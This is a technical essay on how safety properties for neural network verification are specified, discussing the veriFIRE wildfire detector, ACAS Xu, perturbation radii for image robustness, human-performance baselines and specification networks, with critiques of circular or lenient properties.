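For infrared images, the veriFIRE team had to look for quantities that an engineer can name and that affect the pixel values, such as the strength of the fire's signal and the blur of the sensor.

The detector sits on an aircraft and uses two networks. The first searches the stream of infrared images for suspicious spots. The second takes a 25-by-25-pixel crop around each spot from two successive frames and computes a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system raises an alarm. The team's properties concern only the second network, so proving them cannot guard against fires that the first network misses.

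*veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022), the project's first report, describes what potential clients asked for. They showed little interest in local robustness, but wanted a guarantee that if the system detects a small fire in a scene, it will also detect a stronger one in the same scene. The request is easy to defend, because a detector that loses a fire as it grows would be of little use to a fire service. The report is unusually clear about where the property came from.

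To turn the wish into a formula, the team used the way it already made training data. A simulator takes a recorded background without a fire, $b = (b_1, b_2)$, and adds a fire pattern $t$ to the second frame. Multiplying the pattern by a factor $\alpha$ makes the fire stronger and leaves the background alone:

$$x(\alpha) = (b_1,\ b_2 + \alpha t).$$

If $f$ is the network's score, the requirement is that for all factors between 1 and some maximum,

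$$\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ \Rightarrow\ f(x(\alpha_1)) \ge f(x(\alpha_2)).$$

This is monotonicity: confidence must not fall as the signal grows. The property that the team actually verified is weaker. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, compare every stronger fire only with the original one:

$$\text{for every } \alpha \in [1, 2],\quad f(x(\alpha)) \ge f(x(1)).$$

Verifiers don't support "a stronger fire" as a type of input change, so the team built it into the network. They added a layer in front that takes the single number $\alpha$, multiplies the fire pattern by it and adds the background. The verifier then searches over one number instead of 1,250 pixel values, and every solution corresponds to a picture of a fire in front of a real landscape.

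The formula does not match what the clients wanted, as some invented scores show. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.6 and the score is 0.5 at the original strength, 0.7 at one and a half times that strength, and 0.55 at double strength. These scores satisfy the property because none falls below 0.5, yet the system has detected a fire and then missed a stronger one, which is what the clients wanted to exclude. If the score is instead 0.99 at the original strength and 0.98 at double strength, the property fails, although the system would raise an alarm both times.

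So the property is too lenient in one respect and too strict in another. If the network detects the fire at its original strength, the property does give the clients their guarantee for strengths up to double the original. For those cases, requiring the score to stay above $\tau$ instead of above $f(x(1))$ would have matched the guarantee more closely with no extra work.

Refaeli and colleagues don't say why they limit the signal to twice its starting strength. Amir and colleagues point out that simply adding a fire pattern to a background is realistic only while the fire is smaller than a pixel, which might be the reason. But then the limit should depend on how large a fire looks at a given distance, and twice an arbitrary starting strength doesn't reflect that.

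### Sensor blur, and who supplied each number

The other property came from a fact about the hardware. An early fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, so its appearance depends mainly on how the lens and sensor spread the light. Two units of the same sensor model spread it slightly differently because of production tolerances. A detector that works with one unit should also work with another.

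Let $h(x, y, \sigma)$ be the pattern that a point of light produces on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, where $x$ and $y$ give its position within the central pixel and $\sigma$ describes how far the unit spreads the light. Let $I$ be the intensity of the fire, and let $E_b$ be the operation that inserts the patch into background $b$. Refaeli and colleagues require that

$$f\big(E_b(I \cdot h(x, y, \sigma))\big) \ge \tau$$

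for all positions in the pixel, all plausible values of $\sigma$, and all intensities from $I_0$ to $I_1$. The numbers in the two properties come from very different places.

| Part of the property | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Backgrounds | infrared recordings from flights |
| Position, up to half a pixel from the centre | geometry, since a tiny fire can lie anywhere in the pixel |
| Blur function $h$ | the sensor manufacturer's optical simulation, with laboratory measurements as a check |
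| Range of $\sigma$ | differences between sensor units; values confidential |
| Threshold $\tau$ | the permitted rate of false alarms |
| Lowest intensity $I_0$ | simulated fires that the network already detects; value confidential |
| Highest intensity $I_1$ | limits of the sensor and its manufacture; value confidential |
| Growth of the signal, up to a factor of 2 | no stated reason |

The blur function has the best support. The sensor's makers modelled it, and laboratory measurements confirmed that the model's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Verifiers can't process the function directly, so the team trained a small network to approximate it, and the query contains that network.

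The team ran the detector on long recordings without fires and set the threshold $\tau$ to keep the average number of false alarms within the operational limit. Both veriFIRE papers call a missed fire worse than a false alarm. Amir and colleagues describe the threshold as a balance between false alarms and successful detections, while Refaeli and colleagues derive it from false alarms alone. In that derivation, missed fires enter the property only through the lowest intensity $I_0$.

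The choice of $I_0$ is circular because it depends on the network being verified. The team ran the network on simulated fires, looked for a satisfactory minimum intensity that it classified correctly, and made that the lower end of the input set. Any weaker fires that the network misses are outside the input set, so verification cannot find them as counterexamples.

This becomes a practical problem when, for example, a client demands fewer false alarms. The team raises $\tau$, the network needs a stronger signal to exceed it, and a new round of simulation produces a higher $I_0$. The property may still hold even though the system misses fires it used to find. A worse network would likewise be verified against an easier property.

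The property is still useful despite the circularity, because a proof covers every position, blur and intensity in the stated ranges for a given background, which simulation can't do. The verifier also found failures that the choice of $I_0$ had not excluded. The property tests whether the network is as reliable as it appeared in simulation. Deciding whether that is reliable enough requires an intensity limit based on the size and temperature of the smallest fire that a fire service would want reported, the aircraft's distance from it, and how much of its signal reaches the sensor. If the network failed at that intensity, the team would have learned something about the detector and would have no excuse for raising the limit. The word "satisfactory" may mean that somebody at Elbit made this comparison, but the paper doesn't report one.

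Outsiders can't make the comparison either, because the range of $\sigma$ and both intensity limits are confidential. Readers can check how the team set up the queries, but without these values they can't judge whether a proof covers faint fires or only bright ones. A defence company may have good reasons to withhold the values, but a client who relied on these proofs would need to see them.

### What the verifier found

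Refaeli and colleagues checked monotonicity on 2,011 pairs, each made up of a background and a fire pattern. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved the property for 1,134 pairs (56%) and refuted it for the other 877. It solved every query within five minutes.

The blur property was much harder to verify. With a limit of four hours per query, the verifier proved it for 548 backgrounds, refuted it for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251 (62% of the total). It found counterexamples in 44 seconds on average, while proofs took more than two hours. This difference doesn't show that most of the unresolved cases would have ended in proofs, because a fast search is likely to miss a counterexample that depends on a rare combination of position and blur.

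The paper reports 1,698 blur queries, a subset of the backgrounds, in its description of the set-up, but 2,011 in its results. The three outcomes add up to 2,011. The reported average time of 2,188 seconds is also correct only if there were 2,011 queries and the 1,251 timeouts are counted as taking no time. Counting each timeout as four hours gives an average of about three hours, which is more useful for planning such a project.

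The two sets of counterexamples differ in seriousness. In each of the 212 refuted blur queries, a fire of an intensity the network is supposed to detect, viewed by a plausible sensor, scores below the threshold. Each is a missed fire unless the imitation of the blur function is at fault. The 877 counterexamples to monotonicity show only that the score dropped below its starting value. The paper doesn't report how many of them crossed the threshold, and it sets no acceptable number of failures, although it describes the networks as already deployed.

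### Retrain the network or revise the property?

When a verifier finds a counterexample, somebody has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

The ACAS Xu network was supposed to imitate a lookup table, so researchers could sometimes judge a counterexample by comparing the network's advice with the table's. Property 8 states that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network must either repeat that advice or answer "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found a counterexample for which the network's advice differed from the table's, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. They therefore concluded that the network needed retraining.

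Property 2 uses the same input set as property 1, a distant and slow intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score of the five advisories. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report, without saying who made the decision, that this was "later determined to be acceptable", because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

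Their reason is also incomplete, because the tendency explains why the networks fail but doesn't show that the failure is harmless. An intruder at that distance needs at least 44 seconds to arrive, and avoiding unnecessary turns was one of Katz and colleagues' aims for the properties. Steady advice may still be more useful to an aircraft than an early all-clear. An engineer could argue this, and the argument would belong next to the property.

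The contest still includes property 2. When MathWorks checked it on all 45 networks, the property failed on 39 and the check timed out on two. This is fine for a contest, since tools need false properties to refute as well as true ones to prove. But someone who saw the property only in the contest could not know that the people who published it had accepted the failures.

Refaeli and colleagues describe only one response to counterexamples, in which engineers look for the background texture or fire pattern that caused the failure, add similar examples to the training data and retrain. This suits the blur property, where a counterexample means a missed fire. For monotonicity, it would be sensible to re-examine the property first. If many of the 877 counterexamples are drops from 0.99 to 0.98, retraining would take effort to fix a fault that no client had complained about, and might make the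 detector worse at something else. Wildfire detection has no lookup table to settle such cases, so the decision depends on what the clients wanted.

Timeouts can change a property too. Refaeli and colleagues say that unresolved queries mainly lead to adjustments of the verification process, such as "refining domain bounds". That could mean splitting the input set into smaller pieces and checking every piece, which leaves the property unchanged, or it could mean narrowing the range of blur or intensity until the verifier finishes, in which case the range of fires the proof covers depends on the verifier's speed.

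## How much change to an image must a network tolerate, and who decides?

For colour photographs, the best-known perturbation radius ε in local robustness is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Most image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a stored value of 100 may change to anything from 92 to 108, independently of neighbouring values.

The resulting input set includes countless speckled patterns that no camera would record, but it excludes images with some ordinary changes. Suppose a black post with a brightness of 20 stands against a sky of 230. If the camera turns slightly and the picture shifts by one pixel, pixels along the edge of the post change by 210 levels, 26 times the limit. If the sun comes out and every pixel gets 9 levels brighter, that image is also outside the set.

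### A number borrowed from other papers

Researchers mostly use values of ε that others have used. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes 8/255 as common for benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and uses half that value for biomedical images. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists 8/255 as "Medium" on a scale from 2/255 to 32/255. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) sets its limits "following standard adversarial-example evaluations", although its images show financial data, which lens and weather effects don't alter.

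*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), which deals with a simpler kind of classifier, is blunter. As far as its authors know, people have picked perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each data set. They propose to choose ε by how much damage an attack of that size does:

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}.$$

If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 45%, then $\eta = 0.5$, and an analyst who wants that success rate can use the attack's radius. This makes the choice repeatable, but it ties the radius to a classifier's weakness, although the aim was to describe what might happen in front of a camera. If an analyst set ε separately for each network, a fragile network would get a smaller radius and so an easier property, much as the veriFIRE team's lowest fire intensity depended on the network under test.

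### Asking people what they can still see

*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a network should tolerate any change that doesn't affect what a person perceives. An analyst would pick a kind of change that people cope with, such as noise, write it as a formula, and search for the largest amount that makes no difference to them. This early work used an image-quality metric, a formula meant to predict how a viewer would judge a distorted picture, in place of human participants.

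For one street photograph, the metric rated random noise with a variance of up to 0.067 as invisible. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also detected a car that it had missed in the clean picture. On a road that would be an improvement, but it counts as a failure too because the requirement is that the set of detected objects stay the same.

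The limit itself is hard to believe. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means typical deviations of 0.26, or 66 brightness levels, and almost anyone would notice the grain. Hu and colleagues don't state the scale, so a different one may explain the figure, but a formula used to predict what people will notice still needs to be tested with people.

Two years later, most of the same researchers recruited about 2,000 participants through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk for *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022). To choose the image changes, they started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, and kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image can represent. They then checked 50 image changes available in two software libraries. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the list and 31 could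 vary continuously. Several changes often matched the same hazard, so the researchers kept one for each, which left eight. The experiment could not include hazards for which neither library had a function.

Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose "car" or "not car". Each of the eight changes had 1,000 pairs of an original and an altered picture, and five people judged each picture, for a total of 80,000 answers.

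The same software setting can improve a dark picture and wash out a bright one, so the team measured the visible loss instead of the setting. Their measure, $\Delta_v$, runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (everything lost) and again comes from image-quality metrics. They sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals, and the point where people began to contradict the answers given for the originals. The table gives both limits for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

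| Change to the picture | Accuracy holds up to $\Delta_v$ | Answers stay consistent up to $\Delta_v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a network must then be at least as accurate on pictures with a $\Delta_v$ of up to 0.84 as it is on the originals. On the much coarser CIFAR-10 images the limit was 0.61, so an analyst needs a new experiment for each kind of image.

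A weakness of these limits is that they depend partly on the size of the experiment. Each limit lies where a drop in human accuracy becomes statistically significant, and a drop is harder to detect with fewer answers. An experiment with less money for participants would therefore tend to give higher limits, which require networks to tolerate more frost.

The requirement also concerns averages, so it isn't a safety property in the sense of a statement about every input. In an illustration from the paper, ResNet50, a widely used classifier, meets the accuracy requirement by getting one of three pictures right before the change and one of three after it. An analyst can't fix this by requiring a correct answer for every picture within the limit, because the participants didn't get every picture right either.

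Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks by sampling, without a verifier, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the drops were large. One network trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Others were tiny, such as ResNet50's drop from 99.5% to 99.1% under noise. Given the uncertainty reported for that test, ResNet50 could have passed only by scoring a full percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which was impossible because its clean score was already less than half a point below 100%. The size of each drop is therefore better evidence than the fact that all 13 networks failed.

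A later, larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), had 7,718 participants sort pictures altered in 14 ways into 16 classes. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range from no loss to total loss, and the gap was widest for blur. A few networks did better than people on heavily damaged pictures. With Gaussian noise, for example, the three best did so once $\Delta_v$ passed 0.85.

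### Is human vision the right standard?

There is hardly any alternative to human judgement for deciding what an altered picture shows. The label "car" came from people, so if people can no longer find a car in the picture, nobody has grounds for insisting on the label. The case for relying on human judgement is strongest when the change is invisible. As Hu and colleagues argued in 2020, a change that people can't see can't alter what they recognise, while for each kind of visible change somebody has to argue separately that it doesn't.

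A requirement based on human performance doesn't establish how well a network must see to be safe. A driver who can't see through fog can slow down, but a network that sees just as poorly meets the requirement even if the car doesn't slow down. How well the network must perform in fog depends on the car's speed, stopping distance and other sensors.

The experiments also let participants see each image for only 200 milliseconds. The researchers chose such a short glance to make the comparison with a network fair, since it limits how much the brain can rework its first impression. But a safety requirement doesn't aim to be fair to the network. A driver who watches the road for several seconds probably recognises cars that a participant would miss, in which case the measured limits are too low and the requirement is too lenient.

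Human limits can also be too low because some networks outperform people on very noisy pictures. If a requirement stops at the human limit, a later version of such a network could lose that ability without anyone noticing. A human baseline would make little sense for veriFIRE's infrared images of fires smaller than a pixel.

Image damage also affects people and networks differently. In Shen and colleagues' study, four types of random noise affected participants in much the same way, but networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise when the damage was heavy. The researchers can therefore use one human limit for all four types, but they still have to check the network on each. Human performance is a reasonable minimum for a system that takes over a human task, but it is a poor substitute for working out what the task requires.

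### When a permitted change alters what the picture shows

A property can also require too much tolerance. Suppose the input set around an image of a handwritten 3 contains an image that people would read as a 5. Local robustness requires the network to classify both as 3, so a network that correctly classifies the second image as a 5 violates the property.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such pictures among the MNIST digits. The usual radii for MNIST were far larger than 8/255. At ε = 0.4, each pixel may change by up to 102 levels. According to the paper, MNIST was also the only image data set on which researchers could train strongly robust networks at the time, so they seem to have raised the radius as networks became able to tolerate larger changes.

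MNIST shows why this is risky. Its digits are white strokes (1) on a black background (0). At ε = 0.5, any digit can be turned into the same uniform grey, so no network can be robust around both a 3 and a 5. At ε = 0.4, a stroke can be faded to 0.6 and the background around it raised to 0.4, which leaves a contrast of only 0.2. A new stroke drawn at 0.4 on black has a contrast of 0.4, so it stands out more than the faded one. At ε = 0.3, the faded stroke keeps a contrast of 0.4 and the new one reaches only 0.3. The two contrasts are equal at ε = 1/3, and above that the new stroke can stand out more.

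The experiment fits this calculation. For each radius, the researchers used software to make 100 altered digits. The software looked for the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations. One researcher also altered digits by hand in an image editor. They mixed the altered digits with unaltered ones, showed them to 40 people, and counted a label as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new one. At ε = 0.3, people relabelled 21% of the software-made digits and 26% of the handmade ones. At ε = 0.4, they relabelled 37% and 88%.

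The team then tested the pictures for ε = 0.4 on a certified network. Its developers had proved that, for 87% of the test images, no change within that radius could alter the network's correct answer. On the 100 pictures made by software, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A network that always kept the old label would have scored about the same. The proof was mathematically correct and the network did what the property required, but the property required wrong answers for these pictures.

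Training for robustness made this worse. On software-generated pictures whose label had changed at ε = 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while a network trained for robustness at ε = 0.3 agreed only 16% of the time. An engineer who relied on the robustness certificate would have chosen the network that agreed with people less often on these pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a better measure of distance can't solve the problem in general. Suppose a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone with this perfect definition of "small change" could classify any new image by finding the nearest labelled one, and would no longer need the network.

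Digits at ε = 0.4 are an extreme case from 2020, but later work found the same problem at the conventional radius for photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255, and its accuracy was 74%. They then showed people the images that had fooled the network in a small study, and estimated from the answers that people would classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The remaining 10% or so no longer fitted their labels. In one example, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse.

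A verifier searches the same set of images as the attack, so some of its counterexamples at 8/255 may be images that the network classified correctly. The 10% comes from a small study of tiny, blurry images, and the share for detailed photographs could be quite different. It still shows that 8/255 is not always too small to matter.

### Asking an expert about each counterexample

*Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction* (Liu and Liu, 2021) covers a task in which nearby inputs often should have different labels. The network uses about a third of a second of wrist movement to predict whether a person building with Lego is assembling, reaching for a piece, retrieving one or doing something unrelated. A slight change in the hand's path can mean that the person has a different intention.

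Their method uses a verifier to find the input nearest to a training example at which the network changes its answer. If that input is very close to the example, within 0.01 in their experiments, software copies the example's label. Otherwise, an expert chooses the label. Liu and Liu call the input a true adversary if the old label still applies, meaning the network was wrong, and a false adversary if the label has changed and the network was right. Both go into the training data with the expert's label, and the cycle repeats.

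After 5,000 passes through the training data, this network was 92.0% accurate, compared with 81.6% for a network trained in the ordinary way and 84.0% for one trained to keep its answer in a fixed neighbourhood of every example. Ordinary training had reached 85.9% much earlier and then declined, so six percentage points is a fairer estimate of the gain. In another task, a robot had to recognise from camera images when a person wanted a tool. The method reached 90.9%, compared with 86.5% for ordinary training and 87.7% for training with fixed neighbourhoods. Liu and Liu report that the method took significantly more training time and human effort.

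They assume that the expert knows the true label, which is hard to judge for a third of a second of wrist movement. They also assume that small changes rarely alter what an image shows, which the CIFAR-10 study makes doubtful. Someone also has to choose the threshold of 0.01, because no expert looks at anything below it.

Liu and Liu use the expert's labels to improve the network, but an analyst could also use them to correct a property. If an expert finds a false adversary at a distance of 0.03 from an example, a radius of 0.05 is too large around that example, and the analyst can reduce it.

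Expert review of counterexamples only works when the network changes its answer. If the true label changes and the network's answer doesn't, the verifier reports a proof, and the expert has no counterexample to review. The certified digit network would have passed such a review. To find its errors, someone had to look for altered digits without using the network, as Tramèr's team did with an image editor.

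### Cameras, light and blur instead of pixels

Another way to avoid absurd input sets is to vary the things that vary in the world. In a set of slides, Liu (2023), in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, contrasts the usual pixel changes with a requirement she considers more practical for a robot. The network estimates an object's position and orientation, and its error must stay within a bound when the camera moves or the lighting changes. If $R(\theta)$ is the image taken from camera position $\theta$ and $p(\theta)$ is the object's true position and orientation, this becomes

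$$\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,\quad \|f(R(\theta)) - p(\theta)\| \le \delta.$$

Six numbers specify a camera position, three for location and three for direction. The analyst must choose the range of positions $\Theta$ and the permitted error $\delta$, and a robot engineer can discuss both in millimetres and degrees.

In return, someone has to supply more knowledge about the scene and the equipment.

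| What varies | How the analyst describes it | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | one radius ε | at what radius people would relabel the picture |
| Lighting | brightness and contrast, perhaps the direction of the light | hours of operation, the camera's exposure control, shadows and headlights |
| Blur | the width and shape of a blurred point | the lens, the exposure time and vibration |
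| Camera motion | six numbers for place and direction | the distance to everything in view, the lens, and how far the mount can move |

Distance matters for camera motion because near objects move further across the picture than distant ones. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves one centimetre sideways, an object five metres away shifts by two pixels and an object 50 metres away by a fifth of a pixel. A single photograph doesn't contain these distances, or show what is behind the near object, which the movement may bring into view. The human limits above can't be used here, since Shen and colleagues note that their measure of visible loss doesn't apply to geometric changes.

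The advantage of physical variations is clearest for brightness. A pixel ball needs a radius of at least 25/255 to include a picture in which every pixel is 25 levels brighter. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of that size reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. A ball large enough to cover a modest change in the light can therefore also contain pictures that people would label differently. An input set that varies only the brightness covers the same change with a single number, and brightening a picture by 25 levels doesn't change what it shows.

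Simulated physical variations also leave things out. Turning down a photograph's brightness doesn't add the headlights, long shadows and extra sensor noise that a photograph taken at dusk would have. Hu and colleagues (2020) sort the changes that may affect a camera's images into changes in the light, the air, the objects and the camera itself. They leave open how to write a formula for even a simple change, such as a pedestrian wearing different clothes.

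An engineer could combine the two approaches, using a physical model for the large changes and a small ε for the model's errors. They could photograph a test scene from several known positions, compare each photograph with the model's prediction, and set ε from the differences. The value of ε would then be based on measurements of a particular camera. The veriFIRE team could have done something similar with the laboratory measurements that supported its blur model.

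Someone would still have to choose the range of physical variation. For camera motion, the person who mounted the camera on the robot is the one who can say how far it moves.

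## Can another model or the training data supply the property?

An analyst who varies the lighting or the camera's position starts from a picture that somebody has already labelled. But the requirement "if a stop sign is in view, the car must brake" covers every picture with a stop sign in it, and nobody can write that set as a formula. Researchers have tried to get the missing definition from a second network, a simulator, an object detector or the training data. These methods let an analyst state requirements that local robustness can't express, but they leave part of the property's definition to the people who built those tools or prepared the data, who may not know they are helping to define it.

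### A second network that recognises the stop sign

The most direct method comes from Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose a network $f$ turns the front camera's image $x$ into one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. The analyst trains another network $g$, which outputs "yes" if the image shows a stop sign and "no" otherwise. The safety property is then

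$$\text{for every } x,\quad g(x) = \text{yes} \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

Xie and colleagues call $g$ a specification network. The verifier searches for an image on which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ outputs anything other than "decelerate". They built this verifier by extending an existing one, Marabou, without substantially changing its core.

The formula is about the images for which $g$ outputs "yes", not about stop signs themselves. A toy example shows why that matters. Let $s$ be the share of a sign's face that snow covers, from 0 to 1, and suppose people still recognise the sign by its eight-sided outline up to $s = 0.8$. The car's network brakes up to $s = 0.5$. The specification network $g$ outputs "yes" only up to $s = 0.4$, because its training data contained few winter photographs.

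The verifier searches for a sign with $s \le 0.4$ at which the car doesn't brake and finds none, so the property holds. The car then drives past a sign with $s = 0.6$, which both networks missed and the proof didn't cover.

The table keeps the same car and changes only the specification network.

| Specification network outputs "yes" | Verifier's result | The car at 60% snow |
|---|---|---|
| up to 80% snow | counterexample | drives on |
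| up to 40% snow | proof | drives on |
| never | proof | drives on |

A worse specification network makes the property easier to prove, and with one that never outputs "yes" any car would pass.

A proof of the property is still useful, because it shows that $g$ also misses every stop sign the car misses. The car therefore can't miss a larger share of stop signs than $g$ does. If $g$ misses 20 stop signs in a test on 10,000 photographs of them, the car misses at most about 0.2% as well. But the 0.2% comes from testing, and it applies only to roads and weather like those in the photographs.

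When $g$ gives a false alarm, the property requires the car to brake when it shouldn't. For example, $g$ might output "yes" for a red octagon in an advertisement on a bus. If the car's network doesn't brake, the verifier will return the picture as a counterexample, and a team that retrains the network without looking at the picture will teach it to brake for advertisements.

Xie and colleagues advise training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings, to avoid systematic errors. In the toy example, winter photographs for $g$ would be enough to expose the fault. But different photographs don't help if both sets of annotators followed a rule to skip signs that are more than half covered. Xie and colleagues also suggest that public repositories or regulators could supply specification networks. More people would then test each network,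 but any blind spot left in a network would affect every product verified against that network.

Their experiments used German traffic signs, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and handwritten digits. For each of ten classes, they trained five pairs of networks and required $f$ to output the class whenever $g$ detected it. For digits, the verifier found a counterexample for every pair except one, on which it ran out of time. For traffic signs, it proved the property for all 50 pairs, although they had not trained the networks to satisfy it.

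Xie and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of the pictures. Another possible explanation, suggested by the last row of the table, is that some of the specification networks always answered "no", which would make the property hold trivially. These networks had only three hidden layers of five neurons, and a detector for one class among many can be fairly accurate that way. A query for any image on which $g$ outputs "yes" would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report one.

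A specification network can also determine which images a property covers. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reproduce images like those in its training data. An image that it reproduces badly is probably unlike the data, so the property doesn't cover it. The counterexamples for digits were mostly random noise without this restriction, but the ones they show with it look like digits, which makes them far more useful to an engineer. However, an image of a snow-covered sign may also be unlike the data, and the autoencoder could exclude it without anyone considering whether the car should brake for the sign.

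### Definitions taken from the network under test

A specification network at least works from the image itself. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the classifier that decides whether the property applies to an image instead reads the internal values of the network being verified. That network, which Audi developed as a standby system, computes from camera images where the car should steer next. The researchers wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

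In one method, people label images by whether the road bends to the right. A small classifier then learns to reproduce those labels from the neuron values in one of the network's last layers. Since the classifier's output and the steering output are both computed from that layer, the verifier can ignore the earlier layers. This makes the method practical for networks with millions of neurons.

However, the classifier can only use information that the network has kept. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They explain that a network tends to discard in its late layers whatever its output doesn't need. The same limitation is more dangerous for bends. If fog keeps the network from detecting a bend, the layer that the classifier reads won't contain information about the bend either. The proof is then likely to omit the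 images on which the steering goes wrong.

Cheng and colleagues express this blind spot as a number. They write $\gamma$ for the probability that an image shows a bend and the classifier misses it. They then claim the guarantee only with probability $1 - \gamma$, and only if the steering was also safe on all the training images. Suppose one image in ten shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses one bend in twenty. Then

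$$\gamma = 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005,$$

and the guarantee covers 99.5% of images. It also leaves out 5% of the bends, which is the figure a safety engineer would want.

The training data also limits the neuron values that the verification covers. The researchers recorded the range of each neuron on images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes, and assumed that values on the road would stay within these ranges. If a neuron stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 in training, a monitor in the car should raise a warning when it reaches 0.7. This is a good feature of the method, because few assumptions in verification are checked while the system is running. But the monitor can't detect a missed bend if all the values stay in range.

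Under these conditions they proved that the network never suggests steering far left in a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect the network itself is the limitation. A car that goes straight on in a sharp bend also leaves the road, so they proved only the less demanding property.

Geng and colleagues define a class entirely by the network's neurons. In the networks they study, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given image. For the digit 0, they list the neurons that are active for nearly all training images of zeros and those that are inactive for nearly all of them. The property requires the network to classify every image that follows this activation pattern as zero. Such patterns covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images, whereas neighbourhoods of training images covered none.

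Somebody still has to decide what "nearly all" means. The table gives the results for the pattern of the digit 0.

| Share of training zeros in which a listed neuron must agree | Test zeros that follow the pattern (of 980) | Other test digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 967 | 20 |
| 99% | 775 | 1 |
| 95% | 376 | 0 |
| 90% | 111 | 0 |

A lower share adds more neurons to the list, which makes the pattern harder for an image to match. At 100%, the pattern covers almost every zero, but also 20 images with other labels. The property can hold only if the network classifies all 20 as zeros, which is wrong according to their labels. At 95%, the pattern covers no images with other labels, but it also leaves out most of the zeros.

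Similar caution applies to the image labelled 7 that their method classified as a 1. The pattern comes from the network, so the network's agreement with it is not independent evidence that the label is wrong, and a person has to look at the image to check the label.

An activation pattern also applies to only one network. After retraining, the neurons respond to different things and the analyst needs a new pattern. A company therefore couldn't use an activation pattern to show that version 2 of its detector meets the requirement that version 1 met.

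### Generating the images instead

Recognising a scene in an image is hard, but an analyst can also start from the scene and produce the image. In Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, the scene is a car beside a lane marker, and two numbers describe it: the distance $d$ to the marker and the car's angle $\theta$. A network called a decoder, $G$, turns these numbers into a picture of 16 by 16 pixels. The network under test, $f$, estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks the two networks joined together:

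$$\text{for every } (d, \theta) \text{ in the range},\quad |f(G(d, \theta)) - d| < 0.25 \text{ m}.$$

The researchers divided the range into 400 cells. In about 208 hours, the verifier proved the property for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. The counterexamples lay close to the line when the car was turned one way and almost three metres from it when the car was turned the other. Because each counterexample is a position, an engineer can put a car there and check whether the fault is real, which is much harder to do with a speckled image made by changing pixels.

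Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that they define correctness relative to the learned decoder. The decoder learned what a lane marker looks like from 10,000 driving-simulator images, and the distance network under test learned from the same images. If those images contain no worn paint, the decoder is unlikely to draw any, and the network has not been trained to handle it. The proof can then succeed for every cell even if the network fails on a road with worn markers. veriFIRE's learned blur model carries a similar risk, though laboratory measurements supported the function it approximates.

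In a second experiment, the training images included lines with a gap. The decoder received an extra input, $z$, whose meaning it learned by itself. The analyst can choose a range for $z$, such as −0.1 to 0.1, but $z$ has no unit, so someone has to look at the generated images to find out how wide a gap that range allows.

The second property was also easy to satisfy. The permitted error rose to 0.5, while the distances ranged only from 0.75 to 1. A network that output 0.875 for every picture would be wrong by at most 0.125 and would pass in every cell, but the actual network failed in 88 of the 242 cells.

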